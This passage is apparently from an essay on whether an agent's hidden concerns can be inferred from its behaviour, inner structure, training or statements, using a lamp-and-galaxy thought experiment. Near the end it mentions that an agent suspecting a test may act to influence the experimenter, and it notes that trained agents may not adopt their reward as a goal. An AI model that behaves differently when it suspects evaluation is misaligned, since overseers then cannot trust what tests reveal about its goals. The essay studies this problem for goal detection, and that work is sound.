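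Consistency rules out some interpretations but may leave very different ones. Imagine a device with two internal states and a gauge that shows whether a lamp is on. When the gauge reads "on", the device enters the first state and does nothing. When the gauge reads "off", the device enters the second state and presses a button that relights the lamp. The device may believe the gauge and want light. Or it may want darkness and believe that the gauge is reversed and that the button puts the lamp out. These last beliefs would be false, but the device would update them correctly and act in line with them, and no reading would ever contradict them.

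In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, the world that a system has beliefs about need not match its actual surroundings. Even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as taking actions and influencing hidden states. These actions exist only in the interpretation, so consistency alone does not show that a system influences what it supposedly cares about.

### Concerns that never affect a choice

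Suppose two agents both want their lamps on. The second also wants the creatures in a galaxy whose light will never reach it to live without great suffering, and cares about this a million times as much as about the lamp. Neither agent believes that its decisions have any bearing on the galaxy. Let u₁ be the first agent's utility function and u₂ = u₁ + g the second's, where g depends only on the galaxy. In the standard model, g adds the same amount to the expected utility of every policy, so the agents will act the same way if they have the same beliefs about everything except the galaxy and break ties alike. They will also put the same effort into learning about the galaxy, because information is useful to them only if it could change a decision, and information about the galaxy could not.

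The argument does not depend on a particular decision theory, but decision theories differ about what a decision bears on. For a causal decision theorist, it bears only on what it causes, while for Dai's agent it also bears on whatever logically depends on it. Oesterheld's woman who cares about reducing suffering might help to create art because she takes her choice as evidence about what distant art lovers will do, and this would reveal that she cares about suffering far away. A causal decision theorist with the same concern would not do it. So when a person declines to cooperate with distant civilisations, an observer can't tell whether she is indifferent to what happens there or thinks that her choice makes no difference to it.

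Experiments on an agent's surroundings can't show whether it cares about something it believes it can't influence, unless they change that belief. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure detects a utility only if a chain of causes leads to it from one of the agent's decisions. Their interventions can change how a variable depends on its existing causes but cannot add a new cause, so they never connect its decisions to something the agent can't affect, such as a distant galaxy. The same problem arises in one of the exceptions to Richens and Everitt's theorem, where the utility is D + Y, D is the agent's decision, and Y is a random quantity that the decision doesn't affect. The largest D is best whatever Y is, so we can't learn anything about Y or its causes from the agent's choices.

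All this applies only if the remote concern enters as a separate term. It doesn't for the woman writing her will, so an observer could give her evidence of her nephew's character and see whether she changes the will. In the case of the two villages, an observer could tell the agent that the second village has plenty of food and see whether the agent then takes more risks with the first. If so, this is good evidence that the agent cares about the second village, unless it takes the news as a clue to something else, such as the weather in both places.

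Another source of evidence, for a concern that does enter separately, is the agent's inner structure. If a programmer could read the second agent's code and find the term g, she would know that the two agents differ even though they never act differently. This is easiest when the code contains an explicit utility function. Otherwise she has to find out which internal states represent the galaxy and how they enter into the agent's evaluation of outcomes. The theorems on world-models don't identify these states or their role. Levine notes that the first of them shows what an agent's competent behaviour implies about the environment, but not whether or how the agent represents that information.

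The agent's history also provides evidence about its concerns. A designer who wrote g into a utility function has good reason to think it is there. Training is weaker evidence, because a process that scores only behaviour cannot distinguish u₁ from u₂ while the agent believes the galaxy is out of reach. Levine also points out that an agent trained to maximise a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially when its later environment differs from its training environment. The training reward is therefore an unreliable guide to g, even when it refers to the galaxy.

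A person's statement that she cares about the galaxy is evidence of her concern only if she has some separate tendency to report her goals truthfully. Speaking is an action, and two agents whose utilities differ only in a term that speech can't affect have equal reason to make the statement.

The remaining possibility is to change the agents' beliefs so that they think they can affect the galaxy. Suppose both become convinced that pressing a button has a small probability p of sparing the creatures there from suffering, and that they lose as much utility by pressing it as by leaving the lamp off. The first agent will not press it. If the second agent gains k times that loss when the suffering is prevented, it will press the button when pk is greater than 1. If it presses at p = 1/1,000 but not at p = 1/2,000, then k is between 1,000 and 2,000.

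This works only if the agent believes the button is real. A hypothetical question reveals only what the agent would say, and an agent that suspects a test may act to influence the experimenter. An agent that is certain it can't affect the galaxy may also have to change so many other beliefs to accept the button that the experimenter can't be sure which change explains its choice. The method can't be used for some objects. Nobody could convince a mathematician, for example, that pressing a button would change how many pairs of primes differ by two.
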